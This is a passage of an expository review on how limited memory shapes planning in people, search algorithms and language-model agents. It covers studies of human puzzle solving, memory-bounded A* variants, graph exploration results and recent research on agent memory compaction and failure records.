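The model fitted their play best with a capacity of 13.8 bits, slightly more than the 13.3 bits in four random digits. The fitted β_O was 0.71, so the model behaves as though people recognise most of their forgetting but still mistake some of it for progress. The model predicted fairly well how long people took to get each square right (r = 0.75) and less well which squares they would get wrong at a given time (r = 0.49).

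The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time and measured how well each version predicted data not used for fitting. The numbers are differences in log-likelihood from the full model, and lower values mean worse predictions.

| Version of the model | Difference from full model |
|---|---|
| No cost for time | −2,331 |
| No penalty for forgetting | −9,915 |
| Unlimited memory | −30,544 |

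The very large differences are misleading because the calculation includes every square at every moment when someone acts, so a square marked early counts again each time. The ranking is more informative. Removing the memory limit makes the predictions worse than any other change, and removing the planner's awareness of that limit also makes them much worse.

The model has exact information about how much it has forgotten, which is a strong assumption because, as Cheyette and colleagues acknowledge, people's sense of this is likely to be noisy and biased. They also compared the model only with reduced versions of itself, so a different kind of limit, such as wandering attention, might explain the results equally well. The window hid most of the clues, which gave people more to remember than ordinary Minesweeper would, so the estimate of 13.8 bits may partly reflect the window. That estimate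 is also for the whole group, not any one person. *Self-directed gameplay reveals common and divergent patterns in human problem-solving*, by Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, has since examined which parts of problem solving people share and which depend on the person or the puzzle.

### What people keep while they plan

The Minesweeper model forgets at random, but a planner that could choose what to forget would do better to keep whatever might still change its decision. *A Variational Neural Network Model of Resource-Rational Reward Encoding in Human Planning* (Ying, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember selectively in this way. Participants saw six rewards on a branching map, one after another for 1.5 seconds each, and then had to steer a plane along the route with the highest total. Afterwards they were asked to recall about two of the rewards. The study compared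 98 people with a small neural network trained to choose good routes while being penalised for every bit of information it carried from one step to the next.

Both recalled a route's final reward more accurately when the route was good. They were also more accurate when two neighbouring rewards were close in value, which makes sense if precision matters most when a choice is close. On losing routes, people remembered the final reward better when the route had come close to winning.

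These effects are small. The correlation between a route's rank and people's errors was 0.152, so rank explains about 2% of the variation. The effects also have other possible explanations. People recalled the rewards after flying the route, so the flight may have refreshed their memory of the route they chose. Confusing two neighbouring rewards also produces only a small error if they are nearly equal, however carefully people remembered them. The network predicted that people would remember the winning route more precisely when the runner-up was close, but they remembered it about equally well either way.

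People may also save memory by leaving things out from the start. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, score a simplified picture of a problem as follows:

value of a representation = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of elements included

The planner plans with the simplified picture, and the plan's usefulness is how well it works in the real problem. The experiments used mazes with seven obstacles, where each move subtracted 1 point. An obstacle is therefore worth thinking about only if ignoring it would add more than one move.

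After finishing a maze, people had to say which of two obstacles had been in it. They were better at this for obstacles that mattered to the plan, including some far from the route they took. To test whether those obstacles were just easier to notice, Ho and colleagues ran two control groups. One looked at the same pictures for the same length of time without planning, and the other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. Neither group's memory fully accounted for what the planners remembered.

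Both studies are relevant to what a good summary should contain. An agent choosing between two plausible causes of a bug needs the details of both, and can forget most of the forty files that turned out to be irrelevant. But the participants never had to return to a route they had rejected, so the results don't show how much an agent should keep about its failed attempts.

### Searching when the past disappears

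An agent can often look up what it has forgotten, or try something new without remembering everything it has tried. *In search of lost memories* (Ten, Sakaki and colleagues, 2025) studied people in a similar situation. The 197 participants searched grids of 121 squares for points, with 25 clicks per grid. Neighbouring squares had similar payoffs, so participants could use a few results to guess where the best ones were. After each click, the payoff stayed visible on half of the grids and vanished after 0.4 seconds on the rest.

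The researchers had predicted that people would earn less when the payoffs vanished, but overall they did not earn significantly less (p = 0.179). They had a slight disadvantage on the first free click, which faded. They did search differently, clicking more often on a square next to the last one and making fewer long jumps, but they did not click significantly more often on the same square again.

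To explain this, Ten and colleagues built a model in which memories become less reliable instead of disappearing. Each remembered payoff has some random error, with variance

σ² = σ₀² + exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) − 1

f₁ increases with the age of the memory and f₂ is high when the payoff was unsurprising. The weights w₁ and w₂ say how much each of these matters, and if both are zero the person forgets nothing. In the best version, pleasant surprises also have a different effect from unpleasant ones. The fitted weights were higher when the payoffs vanished, which means that people relied more on recent and surprising results.

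The same forgetful model also gave the best predictions when all the payoffs were on the screen. Ten and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to only some of what they can see. If so, making information visible does not ensure that people use it. Similarly, language models sometimes answer with an outdated value even though the latest one is in their context.

The memory manipulation did not affect earnings, so a memory limit can change how someone searches without making the results noticeably worse, at least when the environment is smooth enough for local search to work. The researchers also think their manipulation may have been too mild to show an effect. In Minesweeper, by contrast, each deduction depends on earlier ones, and hiding the answers clearly hurt performance.

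### Disputes about human planning

Researchers haven't settled how often people plan by searching a tree. The most influential experiment is the two-step task, in which a person makes two choices in a row and may then win money. The first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another. After a win that followed the rarer outcome, a planner would take the rarity into account, while someone acting from habit would simply repeat the first choice. The original study found a mixture of planning and habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two later objections, that sophisticated habits can produce behaviour that looks like planning, and that planners who misunderstand the task can seem to be acting from habit. Hu and Lewis raised much the same problem with tests of language models' memory.

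A longer-running dispute concerns how much chess experts rely on searching ahead. Strong players remember real positions much better than weak ones, and one side argues that they win mostly by recognising patterns. The other side points to experiments in which players had to move quickly, or count backwards to occupy their working memory while they thought. Both conditions hurt experts more than novices, so experts do seem to search and to need working memory for it. In 12.5 million online games, players, especially stronger ones, took longer over positions where more calculation would help, which suggests that people spend their thinking time sensibly. Still, nobody has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

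A more basic objection is that finding the optimal way to think can be harder than solving the original problem. Callaway and colleagues calculate the value of every possible state of belief before the first click. Ho and colleagues score every possible simplification of a maze, which requires 128 separate plans for a maze with seven obstacles. People don't do this, and neither group claims that they do. The models describe good planning but don't explain how people come close to it. People might, for instance, learn good habits of thought through practice.

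The Minesweeper model is better in this respect because it specifies each step, but it too leaves some computation out of its memory limit. It simulates the effect of each available clue before choosing one without using any space in its buffer, whereas a person would need some working memory to decide what to think about next.

### Predictions for any planner with a small memory

Despite these problems, the models make predictions that don't depend on whether the planner is a person. One is that a planner with less memory should work on smaller subproblems. In the Minesweeper example, one clue took 5.8 bits and two overlapping clues took 17.6, so a planner with 10 bits should try to finish with one clue before adding the other. Likewise, an agent with limited context should test one suspected cause of a bug and write down the result before it opens the files for the next.

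This holds only if the planner takes its limit into account. With β_O at 0, the Minesweeper model attempts subproblems that are too big for it and gets more of them wrong. An agent that has no information about its budget, or doesn't use that information, might do the same. Lowering the budget would then raise its error rate without changing the size of its subproblems.

The models also predict that a planner with too little memory will go wrong mainly where it has dropped a possibility that hadn't been ruled out, as the Minesweeper model did with the mine at c. An agent's saved contexts would show whether it had dropped the right explanation, without any evidence against it, before reaching a wrong conclusion. But an agent's summaries don't drop things at random, so its errors may be biased, for example towards the explanation it already favoured.

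Written records should help more as a task proceeds, because there is nothing to write down at the start and later steps depend on a growing number of earlier results. An overall success rate would hide this, so it is better to compare agents with and without notes stage by stage. They should do about equally well until the first compaction, after which the agents with notes should do better. If notes help from the first steps, the early benefit must come from something other than saving memory, perhaps from making the agent plan more carefully before it acts.

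## What can an agent forget without choosing worse?

When an agent has too little memory to keep everything, the harm from forgetting a detail depends on whether that detail would have changed its next choice. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) builds a theory of agent memory on this idea. The theory measures a memory by how much worse the agent chooses with it than with its full history, whereas most memory systems for agents keep whatever is recent, seems important or resembles the current request.

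### When two histories can share a memory

Suppose an agent has tried and failed to upload a file. It can retry (action A) or ask its user for wider permissions (action B). The table gives invented probabilities that each action gets the file uploaded after three different histories. An action's loss is the difference between its probability of success and that of the best action for the same history.

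| History | Value of A | Value of B | Loss from A | Loss from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: error 503, server unavailable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2: connection dropped halfway | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3: error 403, access denied | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

Histories 1 and 2 read differently, but retrying is best after both, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting which one happened. Histories 1 and 3 might differ by only one digit in the error code, but if the agent can't tell them apart, it has to act the same way after both. Retrying loses 0.8 if access was denied, and asking for permissions loses 0.7 if the server was down, so an agent that merges these two histories loses at least 0.7 in the worst case.

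In the general version, the agent has K memory states. It sees the current request in full, but all it knows about the past is which state it is in. Let μ(h, a) be the expected value of action a after history h, for a given request. The loss from an action is

Δ(h, a) = max_b μ(h, b) − μ(h, a)

and the decision distance between two histories is

d(h, h′) = min_a max{Δ(h, a), Δ(h′, a)}

The decision distance between two histories is the larger of an action's two losses, minimized over all actions. Two histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε exactly when their decision distance is at most ε, which means that a single action is within ε of the best for both. A larger group can share a state when one action is within ε of the best for every history in it. These conditions follow because an agent that can't distinguish between histories has to do the same thing after all of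 them. They don't depend on how similar the histories look.

The trade-off between memory and loss is then

ε*(K) = the smallest worst-case loss that any grouping into K states allows

In the upload example, the loss is 0.7 with one state. It falls to 0 with two states, when histories 1 and 2 share one state and history 3 has the other. A third state doesn't reduce the loss further.

The worst case is not always the right standard. If the three histories are equally common, always retrying loses 0.27 on average and always asking for permissions loses 0.40, so retrying is better on average even though asking has the smaller worst-case loss. The theory also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that couldn't tell history 1 from history 3 and retried 47% of the time would have an expected loss of about 0.37 after either, well below 0.7.

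### Why the best grouping is hard to find

Comparing histories two at a time doesn't show whether an agent can safely merge three or more. Suppose one repair works only after histories X and Y, another only after Y and Z, and a third only after X and Z. Every pair has a repair in common, so all the decision distances are 0, but no repair works after all three. An agent that merged all three would sometimes fail.

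*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proves that finding the best way to group histories is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of deciding whether K sets from a given collection can together include every item on a list. Each item becomes a history, and each set becomes an action that has value 1 after the histories in that set and 0 after the others. K memory states are then enough to avoid any loss exactly when K sets cover the list. A fast method for grouping histories would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly.

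This may not matter much in practice. In simulated problems with 20 situations, few enough to try every grouping, a fast approximate method had a worst-case loss of 0.161 with three memory states, compared with the best possible 0.148. With five or more states, it nearly always matched the best possible loss. The bigger problem for an agent is probably that it doesn't know the values in the table, especially for actions it has never tried.

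### What a failure record has to keep

The coding agent that raised a timeout from 5 seconds to 30 might write in its summary that "raising the timeout did not help". That sentence fits at least two histories. In one, the test ran with the new limit and still failed, so trying again would waste time. In the other, the program never reloaded its configuration file, so the test ran with the old limit, and the agent should restart the program and repeat the test. The summary gives the gist of both histories but doesn't show which one happened, so the agent can't tell from it which action to take.

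A few more words, such as "the log confirms the 30-second limit", would distinguish them. In a failure record, the reason for the failure, or at least the conditions under which it happened, is therefore more important than a full account of the attempt. Repeating a failed action is sometimes correct, so the number of repeats is a poor measure of bad memory unless one also checks what had changed.

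### Compressing before the question is known

The theory makes the agent's task easier by letting it choose a memory state after seeing the current request, with the whole history still available. But an agent that compacts its context has to write the summary before it knows what it will need.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat this as a problem in rate-distortion theory, which Jakob and Gershman applied to human visual memory. The rate is the amount of memory used, and the distortion is the resulting loss in performance. For a memory that holds B bits, they give a lower limit on the probability of a wrong answer:

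P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N

H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty in bits about the answer Y for someone who knows the question Q but has no memory of the history, and N is the number of possible answers. Suppose the agent has to say which of 1,024 equally likely code changes introduced a bug, and its history identifies the right one. The uncertainty is 10 bits, so with a 4-bit memory the error rate is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%. The actual error rate is much higher, because 4 bits can only narrow 1,024 candidates to 64, which leaves a 1 in 64 chance of guessing correctly. The formula gives a loose limit, but it applies to any kind of memory, however well the agent writes its summaries.

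An agent needs more memory when it doesn't know which question it will face. If it may face any one of 32 unrelated yes-or-no questions, it needs only 1 bit if it knows which one is coming and 32 bits if it doesn't. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the extra memory as roughly the uncertainty about the question. That would be 5 bits here, but the agent needs 31, so their estimate is far too low when the questions depend on unrelated facts. They also stress that it matters whether the agent can recover what it dropped. If the original logs are still in a file, an agent that kept the wrong information can search them and still find the answer.

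### Evidence from long conversations

The theory led to a method called DeMem, which stores short texts in a limited number of slots (ten in the main experiments). It puts new material in an existing slot by default and splits a slot only when it finds evidence of a conflict. To check for a conflict, it takes two questions that draw on the same slot and tries to answer both from each of several candidate texts. Language models score the answers against the correct ones, and DeMem splits the slot if no single text produces good answers to both questions.

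The main test was LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations. For 1,000 pairs of questions, the researchers measured how similar the relevant passages were and whether one short text could hold enough evidence to answer both questions. The correlation was only 0.103. Similarity scored 0.548 at predicting which pairs could share a text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The theory's own condition is slightly different, since it requires one action that suits two histories rather than one text that holds the evidence for two questions. But the result suggests that similarity is a poor guide to what can share a memory.

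With the same amount of text, DeMem supplied 83% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 66% for similarity search and 63% for keyword search. A selector given advance information about which passages mattered reached 89%. DeMem's lead over similarity search was largest on questions about time, at 81% to 54%, presumably because conversations about the same subject in March and in June look similar.

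The researchers also examined 127 questions that similarity search got wrong and DeMem got right. In 58% of them, the retrieved text lacked the evidence, and in another 27% it contained the evidence but irrelevant passages obscured it. Leaving out the questions that DeMem also got wrong probably exaggerates the share of errors due to poor selection.

GPT-4.1-mini answered 92.0% of the questions correctly with DeMem, 90.6% with the best rival system and 76.3% with the full conversation. Scores varied by about four points from run to run, so DeMem's lead over the rival could be due to chance. Its much larger lead over the full conversation fits the evidence that models use long contexts poorly.

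DeMem learns from correct answers while it organises its memory, and a working agent often wouldn't have those answers. With an older Qwen model, DeMem scored 49.0%, while two other methods that also learn from feedback scored 46.6% and 45.0%. It tolerates bad feedback well. When the researchers reversed 20% of the scores it learned from, its accuracy with GPT-4o-mini fell only from 91.1% to 88.9%.

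There is less evidence from agents that act. On MemoryArena, a benchmark where later sessions depend on earlier ones, DeMem completed 24% of tasks on average, compared with an average of 20% for four retrieval systems and 16% for a long context. The theory treats each decision as an independent draw, so one choice has no effect on the next situation, but in a long run it usually does. Retrying after an "access denied" error may waste only one step, since the agent can ask for permission next, but overwriting the only copy of a file may ruin the whole task. Measuring the harm from a merged memory therefore requires following the run to its end.

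### The same failure record at two moments

In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing records of failed attempts from an agent's memory. They restored an agent to the same point in a task several times and let it continue with the record intact, replaced by a short summary, or deleted. They then measured whether the agent succeeded and how many prompt tokens it used.

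In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was planning a course timetable and had tried six courses in the same slot, all of which failed the checks. The summary listed the six courses as invalid when tested but left out the reasons. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five runs with the full record, but failed every run with the summary or with the record deleted. At step 27, it succeeded in every run under all three conditions, and the summary cut the tokens used in the rest of the run from 23,754 to 21,846. Deleting the record more than tripled token use, because the agent needed 12 steps instead of 2 to find a valid course.

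Neither the record nor its summary changed between the two moments, so a rule based only on the record's text cannot give the right choice both times. A shorter record also doesn't necessarily reduce the tokens a run uses. At every point measured from step 17 to step 25, the agent with the summary succeeded but used more total tokens than the agent with the full record.

The missing reasons may explain the failures at step 15. A course that clashes with another becomes possible if the other one moves, but a course that breaks a fixed rule stays impossible, and the summary doesn't distinguish the two. However, the last of the six failures happened at step 15 itself, so the summary also replaced what the agent had just been doing, and losing that could have caused mistakes by itself. The evidence also comes from only one task and one model.

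The wider comparison covered six kinds of planning task and five models. The table gives the percentage of continuations that succeeded. The last column shows the results when Chen and colleagues used their own method, RECAP, to decide what to do with each record.

| Model | Keep | Summarise | Delete | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 81.5 | 73.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.6 |
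| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 | 97.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 | 91.9 |

Summarising every record lowered success on all five models, and on four of them it did worse than deleting the records. The summaries came from a fixed template that named each failed candidate and marked it as invalid, without giving reasons. A bare list of failures may be worse than no record if it discourages the agent from trying options that have since become valid, though the study didn't test this. A summary that kept the reasons might do much better. The comparison also favours keeping the record, because the researchers selected tasks that the agent had already solved with its full history.

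RECAP checks how a record relates to the current state of the task, such as whether the agent has since filled the slot where the attempts failed. It edits the record only if it predicts that doing so will save tokens with little risk of harm. The success rate stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the rate with everything kept, but the savings were small, at 2.1% of prompt tokens on Hunyuan-A13B. On Qwen3-14B, a simple rule based on the record's age saved slightly more than RECAP with the same success rate. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a record's value changes during a run than that RECAP can predict the change.

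### When summaries are made from summaries

Each of these continuations included one edit, but a long run may go through many compactions. Colaco and Lahjouji found in July 2026 that researchers "almost never" measure the effects of repeated compaction. Two popular benchmarks for conversational memory, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, test whether a system can recall and combine facts, but not how its errors build up over many rounds of compression.

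Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries if the agent can't recover the original text, and stay roughly level if it can. Simple forgetting would not produce the faster growth. If each compaction has a 10% chance of losing a particular fact, the chance it is gone is 41% after five compactions and 65% after ten, so the second five do less damage than the first five. Errors speed up only if they cause further errors, as when a summary wrongly states that the agent has ruled out a timing problem and the agent then looks elsewhere. Researchers could distinguish the two processes by counting, after each compaction, how many facts have disappeared and how many false statements have replaced them.

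## Why would a memory limit send an agent back to dead ends?

An agent that loses the record of a failure may try the same thing again. Suppose an agent is in a room with six corridors. One leads out, and the other five lead back to the room. The agent remembers its last m failures and picks at random among the remaining corridors.

Let n be the number of corridors. Until its memory is full, the agent never repeats itself. It makes try k + 1 only if the exit was not among the first k corridors, which has probability (n − k)/n. Adding these probabilities for k from 0 to m − 1 gives the average number of tries before the memory fills. With probability (n − m)/n, the agent is still inside at that point. It then chooses among n − m corridors each time, one of which is the exit, so it needs another n − m tries on average. The expected total is

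E(m) = Σ (n − k)/n + (n − m)²/n, where the sum runs from k = 0 to m − 1

With six corridors and three remembered failures, the agent needs an average of 6/6 + 5/6 + 4/6 + 9/6 = 4 tries. An agent that remembers everything needs an average of 3.5, so anything above that comes from retrying dead ends. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 0.4 tries for each memory slot.

| Failures remembered | Expected tries | Repeated tries | Tries plus memory charge |
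|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.50 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.17 | 1.67 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 0.17 | 5.27 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 0.00 | 5.50 |

The third memory slot saves half a try, which is more than its charge, but the fourth saves only a third of a try, which is less. A resource-rational agent therefore remembers three failures and repeats half a try on average, so some repetition is rational.

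How many failures an agent should remember depends on how much context a note takes up compared with another failed attempt. If a note takes 50 tokens and a failed attempt adds 900, the note uses about 6% as much context. At that ratio, even a fifth memory slot is worthwhile, and the agent should remember every failure. A coding agent that repeats a long experiment because its summary left out one line is probably making a poor tradeoff.

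The example also assumes the agent picks corridors at random. A good search order can greatly reduce how much the agent has to remember. If it works from left to right, it can avoid repeating a corridor by remembering only the last one it tried.

### Forgetting a branch but keeping its score

A corridor either leads out or it doesn't, but an agent often has to drop a line of attack that merely looks worse than another. Computer scientists have studied this problem in A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path to a goal. A* gives each position n a score:

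f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

A* scores each position as g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the position and h is an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true value. It always continues from the position with the lowest score. It stores every position it generates, which can fill a computer's memory within minutes.

*Efficient memory-bounded search methods* (Russell, 1992) introduced SMA*, a search algorithm that works with a fixed amount of memory. When the memory is full, SMA* deletes the position with the worst score among those at the ends of its paths. It first passes that score back to the position one step earlier.

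Suppose branch A starts with a score of 4 and branch B with 5, where lower is better. SMA* explores A first and finds that its two continuations score 6 and 7, so it raises A's score to 6 and turns to B. If it needs space, it deletes A's continuations. It loses the record of which way to go from A but keeps the record that nothing beyond A scores below 6. If B's continuations then score 8, A is the best option again, and SMA* has to regenerate what it deleted.

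That return is sensible because the alternative has got worse. Without the backed-up score, A's score would have gone back to 4, and the algorithm would have returned to A before trying B. In an agent's summary, a line such as "the server looked an unlikely cause" serves the same purpose as the score of 6. If the summary omits that line, the server looks as promising as it did at the start.

Some of this information still disappears. A complete dead end can have a score of infinity, which stops the algorithm from entering it again. But the position before it takes the lowest score among its continuations, so if those scores are infinity and 6, it gets a 6. If the algorithm later drops that position too, it loses the warning about the dead end. An agent can lose warnings in the same way when it summarizes earlier summaries.

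Russell tested SMA* on ten sliding-tile puzzles with different amounts of memory. With more than 32% of the memory that A* used, SMA* did no extra work. Across the range, the number of positions it expanded was roughly proportional to memory to the power −1.33, so halving a small memory multiplied the work by about 2.5.

"Memory-Bounded A* Graph Search" (Zhou and Hansen, 2002) examines what a search algorithm should do when it finds a better path to a position it has already explored. An earlier version of the algorithm deleted everything it had learned beyond that position. Updating those results instead made the search up to 66% faster when memory was small, but made no difference when memory was ample. The benefit also depended on good estimates, since poor ones are hardly worth preserving. By the same reasoning, an agent benefits from remembering that it judged a cause unlikely only if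 it is good at judging causes.

### How the repeated work grows

An older algorithm, IDA*, uses far less memory. It explores every path up to a certain score, and if it doesn't find the goal, it raises the limit and starts again from the beginning. If each round covers twice as many positions as the last, all the rounds together take only about twice as much work as the final one. For example, rounds of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 positions add up to 2,047. But if each round adds only one position, covering 1,000 positions takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 steps. Russell points out that this can happen when nearly every path has a different score, as in planning a delivery route.

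Recursive best-first search (RBFS) also remembers the alternatives next to its current path. It stays in one branch until another looks better, then drops the details of the first. Hatem, Kiesel and Ruml (2015) explain in *Recursive Best-First Search with Bounded Overhead* that RBFS repeats little work when the promising positions are close together and more when they are widely scattered. In the worst case, the promising positions alternate between two branches, and RBFS redoes its earlier steps at each switch before taking one new step. The total work can then grow with the square of the number of positions, as it can with IDA*.

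Hatem and colleagues limit this by making the search cover at least twice as many positions each time it returns to a branch. If a branch is 20 steps long and each visit goes one step further than the last, reaching the end takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. If the visits double in length, it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 20 = 51. With longer visits, the first solution found may not be the best, so the search has to continue until it has ruled out anything better.

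A coding agent may suspect that either the server or the database is causing a bug, and switch between them as each new log line makes the other seem more likely. If it loses its earlier findings whenever it switches, it will spend most of its time rereading the same files. It should either write down what it found before switching or investigate one possibility for longer.

### Marks left in the environment

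An explorer can also store information in the place it is exploring. In the usual mathematical version, the explorer moves around a graph, a network of nodes joined by connections. It can see numbered exits at each node, but the nodes have no names, so it can't recognise one it has visited before. *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs* (Czyzowicz, Dobrev and colleagues, 2009) reviews what is known about how much memory the explorer needs.

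Budach proved that no finite automaton, meaning an explorer with a fixed number of memory states, can explore every graph. In a graph where every junction looks alike, the explorer must eventually return to an earlier memory state, and it then repeats the same sequence of turns. Someone who knows the explorer's rules can build a graph in which that sequence never reaches some nodes.

Later results by Rollik and Reingold show that the memory needed for n nodes grows as log n bits. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a million nodes require some fixed multiple of 20 bits, and doubling the number of nodes adds only a constant number of bits.

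An explorer needs even less memory if the nodes can be marked. Cohen and colleagues showed that with two bits of advice at each node, an explorer with constant memory can visit every node in a number of moves proportional to the number of connections, but someone who already knows the graph has to put the advice there. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, studied an explorer that makes its own marks with pebbles it can drop and pick up again. With constant memory, it needs on the order of log log n pebbles to explore a graph of n nodes, and that many are enough. For a million nodes, log log n is only about 4. The explorer first finds a short walk it can repeat, then uses the positions of pebbles along it as extra memory, which lets it find a longer walk.

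An ordered environment can even make marks unnecessary. Czyzowicz and colleagues show that if someone numbers the exits in the right way, an explorer with no memory can tour all n nodes in at most 4⅓n moves. This generalizes the left-to-right rule for corridors.

For a coding agent, an instruction file written by someone who knows the project is like the advice, and the agent's own notes are like the pebbles. The explorer finds each piece of advice at the node where it needs it. A comment such as "30 seconds tried, test still fails" next to the timeout setting has the same advantage over a note in a separate file, because the agent will see it just before changing the setting.

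These theorems don't show that an agent has to go in circles. The impossibility result doesn't carry over because agents can usually tell the places they visit apart. Files, tests and web pages have names, and Czyzowicz and colleagues note that when nodes have names, ordinary depth-first search explores a graph with m connections in 2m moves. A context of even 2,000 tokens can also hold far more than a few dozen bits.

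Names help only while the agent still has a list of the ones it has tried. Some situations also look alike. For example, a test can fail with the same message whether or not the program loaded the new timeout.

### Repeating work that succeeded

A memory limit can make an agent repeat successful steps as well as failures. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (October 2026), Zhao, Guo and colleagues work out how much of this repetition is unavoidable for a certain computation. They define the Language Model Agent Machine, a mathematical model of a harness that handles information in blocks of fixed size. The context holds C blocks, and an external memory holds S. A call to the language model can use only the blocks in the context. The harness can move or copy blocks, but it must call the model or a tool to produce new content.

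The computation has two chains of n steps, where n is a power of two. Each step in the second chain needs the previous step's result and one result from the first chain. The second chain uses the first chain's results in a scrambled order, which for n = 8 is 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8. An agent that can store all eight results of the first chain needs 16 calls, one for each step.

Now suppose the agent can keep only results 1 and 5, plus whatever it is working on. To get result 3, it has to redo steps 2 and 3, and to get result 7, it has to redo steps 6 and 7. Results 2 and 6 take one repeated step each, and results 4 and 8 take three each. That makes 12 extra calls, for a total of 28.

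Zhao and colleagues prove that the smallest possible number of calls, N, satisfies

(1/32) × (n²/(C + S) + n) ≤ N ≤ 4 × (n²/(C + S) + n)

provided that C is at least 3 and C + S is at least 4. For n = 1,024, the expression n²/(C + S) + n is 66,560 with room for 16 blocks, 17,408 with room for 64 and 2,048 with room for 1,024. The two limits are a factor of 128 apart, so the theorem is much better at describing how the number of calls grows than at predicting it for a particular case. The number of calls grows in proportion to n only if the total memory does too.

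Only C + S, the combined size of the context and the external store, matters here. An agent with a small context and a large store can avoid repetition about as well as one with a large context, although it has to move blocks between the two, at most 2n times in Zhao and colleagues' construction. How the agent reads the store also matters. In another of their problems, each entry in a table of n entries gives the location of the next one to read. An agent that can jump to any entry follows k of these links in k reads. One that moves through the table an entry at a time, and follows only links it has already read, needs at least 3kn/256 moves on average when k is between 2 and n/4. For 10 links in a table of 1,000 entries, that is at least 117 moves. A searchable store should therefore be more useful than a log the agent has to scroll through.

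The theorem about repeated calls assumes that each call does at most one step, but a strong model can avoid the limit by doing many steps in one call. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 linked maths problems. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, it used 1,311 input tokens and got every problem right in 64 chains. When it worked step by step with checks, it used 3,217 tokens per chain and got all 70 right. The scrambled order is also an unusually bad case, because most real tasks reuse recent results more often than old ones.

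### People who avoid going back

Psychologists studied the same problem in people long before language-model agents existed. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) distinguishes how people proceed with a puzzle from how they back up when an approach fails. Backing up depends mostly on their memory of earlier states, and scratch paper makes more of those states available. Some puzzles also physically prevent people from jumping back to an earlier state. For example, someone who has written down an earlier position of a Rubik's cube still can't return to it in one move.

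In *A process model for water jug problems* (1976), Michael Atwood and Peter Polson modelled people who had to measure out water by pouring it between jugs. In a typical puzzle, the jugs hold 8, 5 and 3 litres, the largest starts full, and the goal is to have 4 litres in each of the two larger jugs. The jugs have no markings, so each pour continues until one jug is empty or the other is full.

Atwood and Polson's model selects one move at a time, without planning ahead or setting subgoals, and it accounts well for what people did. It also tracks how familiar each state is and is less likely to choose moves that lead to more familiar states.

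A simplified solver shows why memory matters in this puzzle. Suppose it always picks the move that brings the two larger jugs closest to 4 litres each, measured by the sum of the two differences, and never returns to a state it remembers. From 8-0-0 it goes to 3-5-0 and then to 3-2-3. The best-scoring move from there is back to 3-5-0, so a solver with no memory alternates between those two states forever.

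If it remembers the last three states before the current one, it gets further:

3-5-0 → 3-2-3 → 6-2-0 → 6-0-2 → 1-5-2

By then it has forgotten 3-5-0, which again looks best, so it cycles through the same five states forever. With a memory for four states, it avoids 3-5-0 and solves the puzzle in seven moves. Two slots are also enough if the solver permanently keeps 3-5-0 in one and uses the other for the latest state. The solver needs the record of 3-5-0 most because that state keeps looking attractive, but a rule that drops the oldest record first removes it.

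People don't behave this rigidly, and in Atwood and Polson's model familiarity only makes a move less likely, so chance should eventually break such a loop. Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, extended the model to puzzles about crossing a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. They used four versions with the same structure but different stories. The story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it strongly affected how many illegal moves they tried. The extended model accounts for both results by combining a preference for moves towards the goal, assumptions about memory and a separate process that detects illegal moves. Searching in circles and breaking the rules therefore seem to be different kinds of mistake, so an experiment on agents should count them separately.

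These models fit people's moves, which is indirect evidence about memory because a person may avoid an earlier state by working out where a move leads, without remembering that they have been there.

In *The Strategic Use of Memory for Frequency and Recency in Search Control*, Howes and Payne (2001) watched people search mazes of words on a screen for a target five levels down. At each point, a participant could choose one of two words or go back. Nobody searched the same wrong part of the maze more than a handful of times. People who always tried the top word first and the bottom word on their return found the target more efficiently than those who chose at random.

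Howes and Payne first tried to model this with one familiarity score for each option, which rose with how often and how recently a person had chosen it. This worked for the first search. On later searches for the same target, an option could be familiar because it had led to the target before or because the person had just tried it and failed. A model that preferred familiar options could therefore repeat the same mistake forever. The version that worked kept frequency and recency separate, so it could distinguish choices in the current search from choices in earlier ones.

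The model's memory was also unreliable. It sometimes forgot an option it had tried, and sometimes wrongly remembered trying one. False memories can be worse than forgetting, because they can rule out the correct path. The model recovered through a rule that restarted the search when it seemed to have tried everything. An agent may need a similar rule, since a false line in its summary could mark the real cause of a bug as a dead end.

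### Predictions for agents with a small budget

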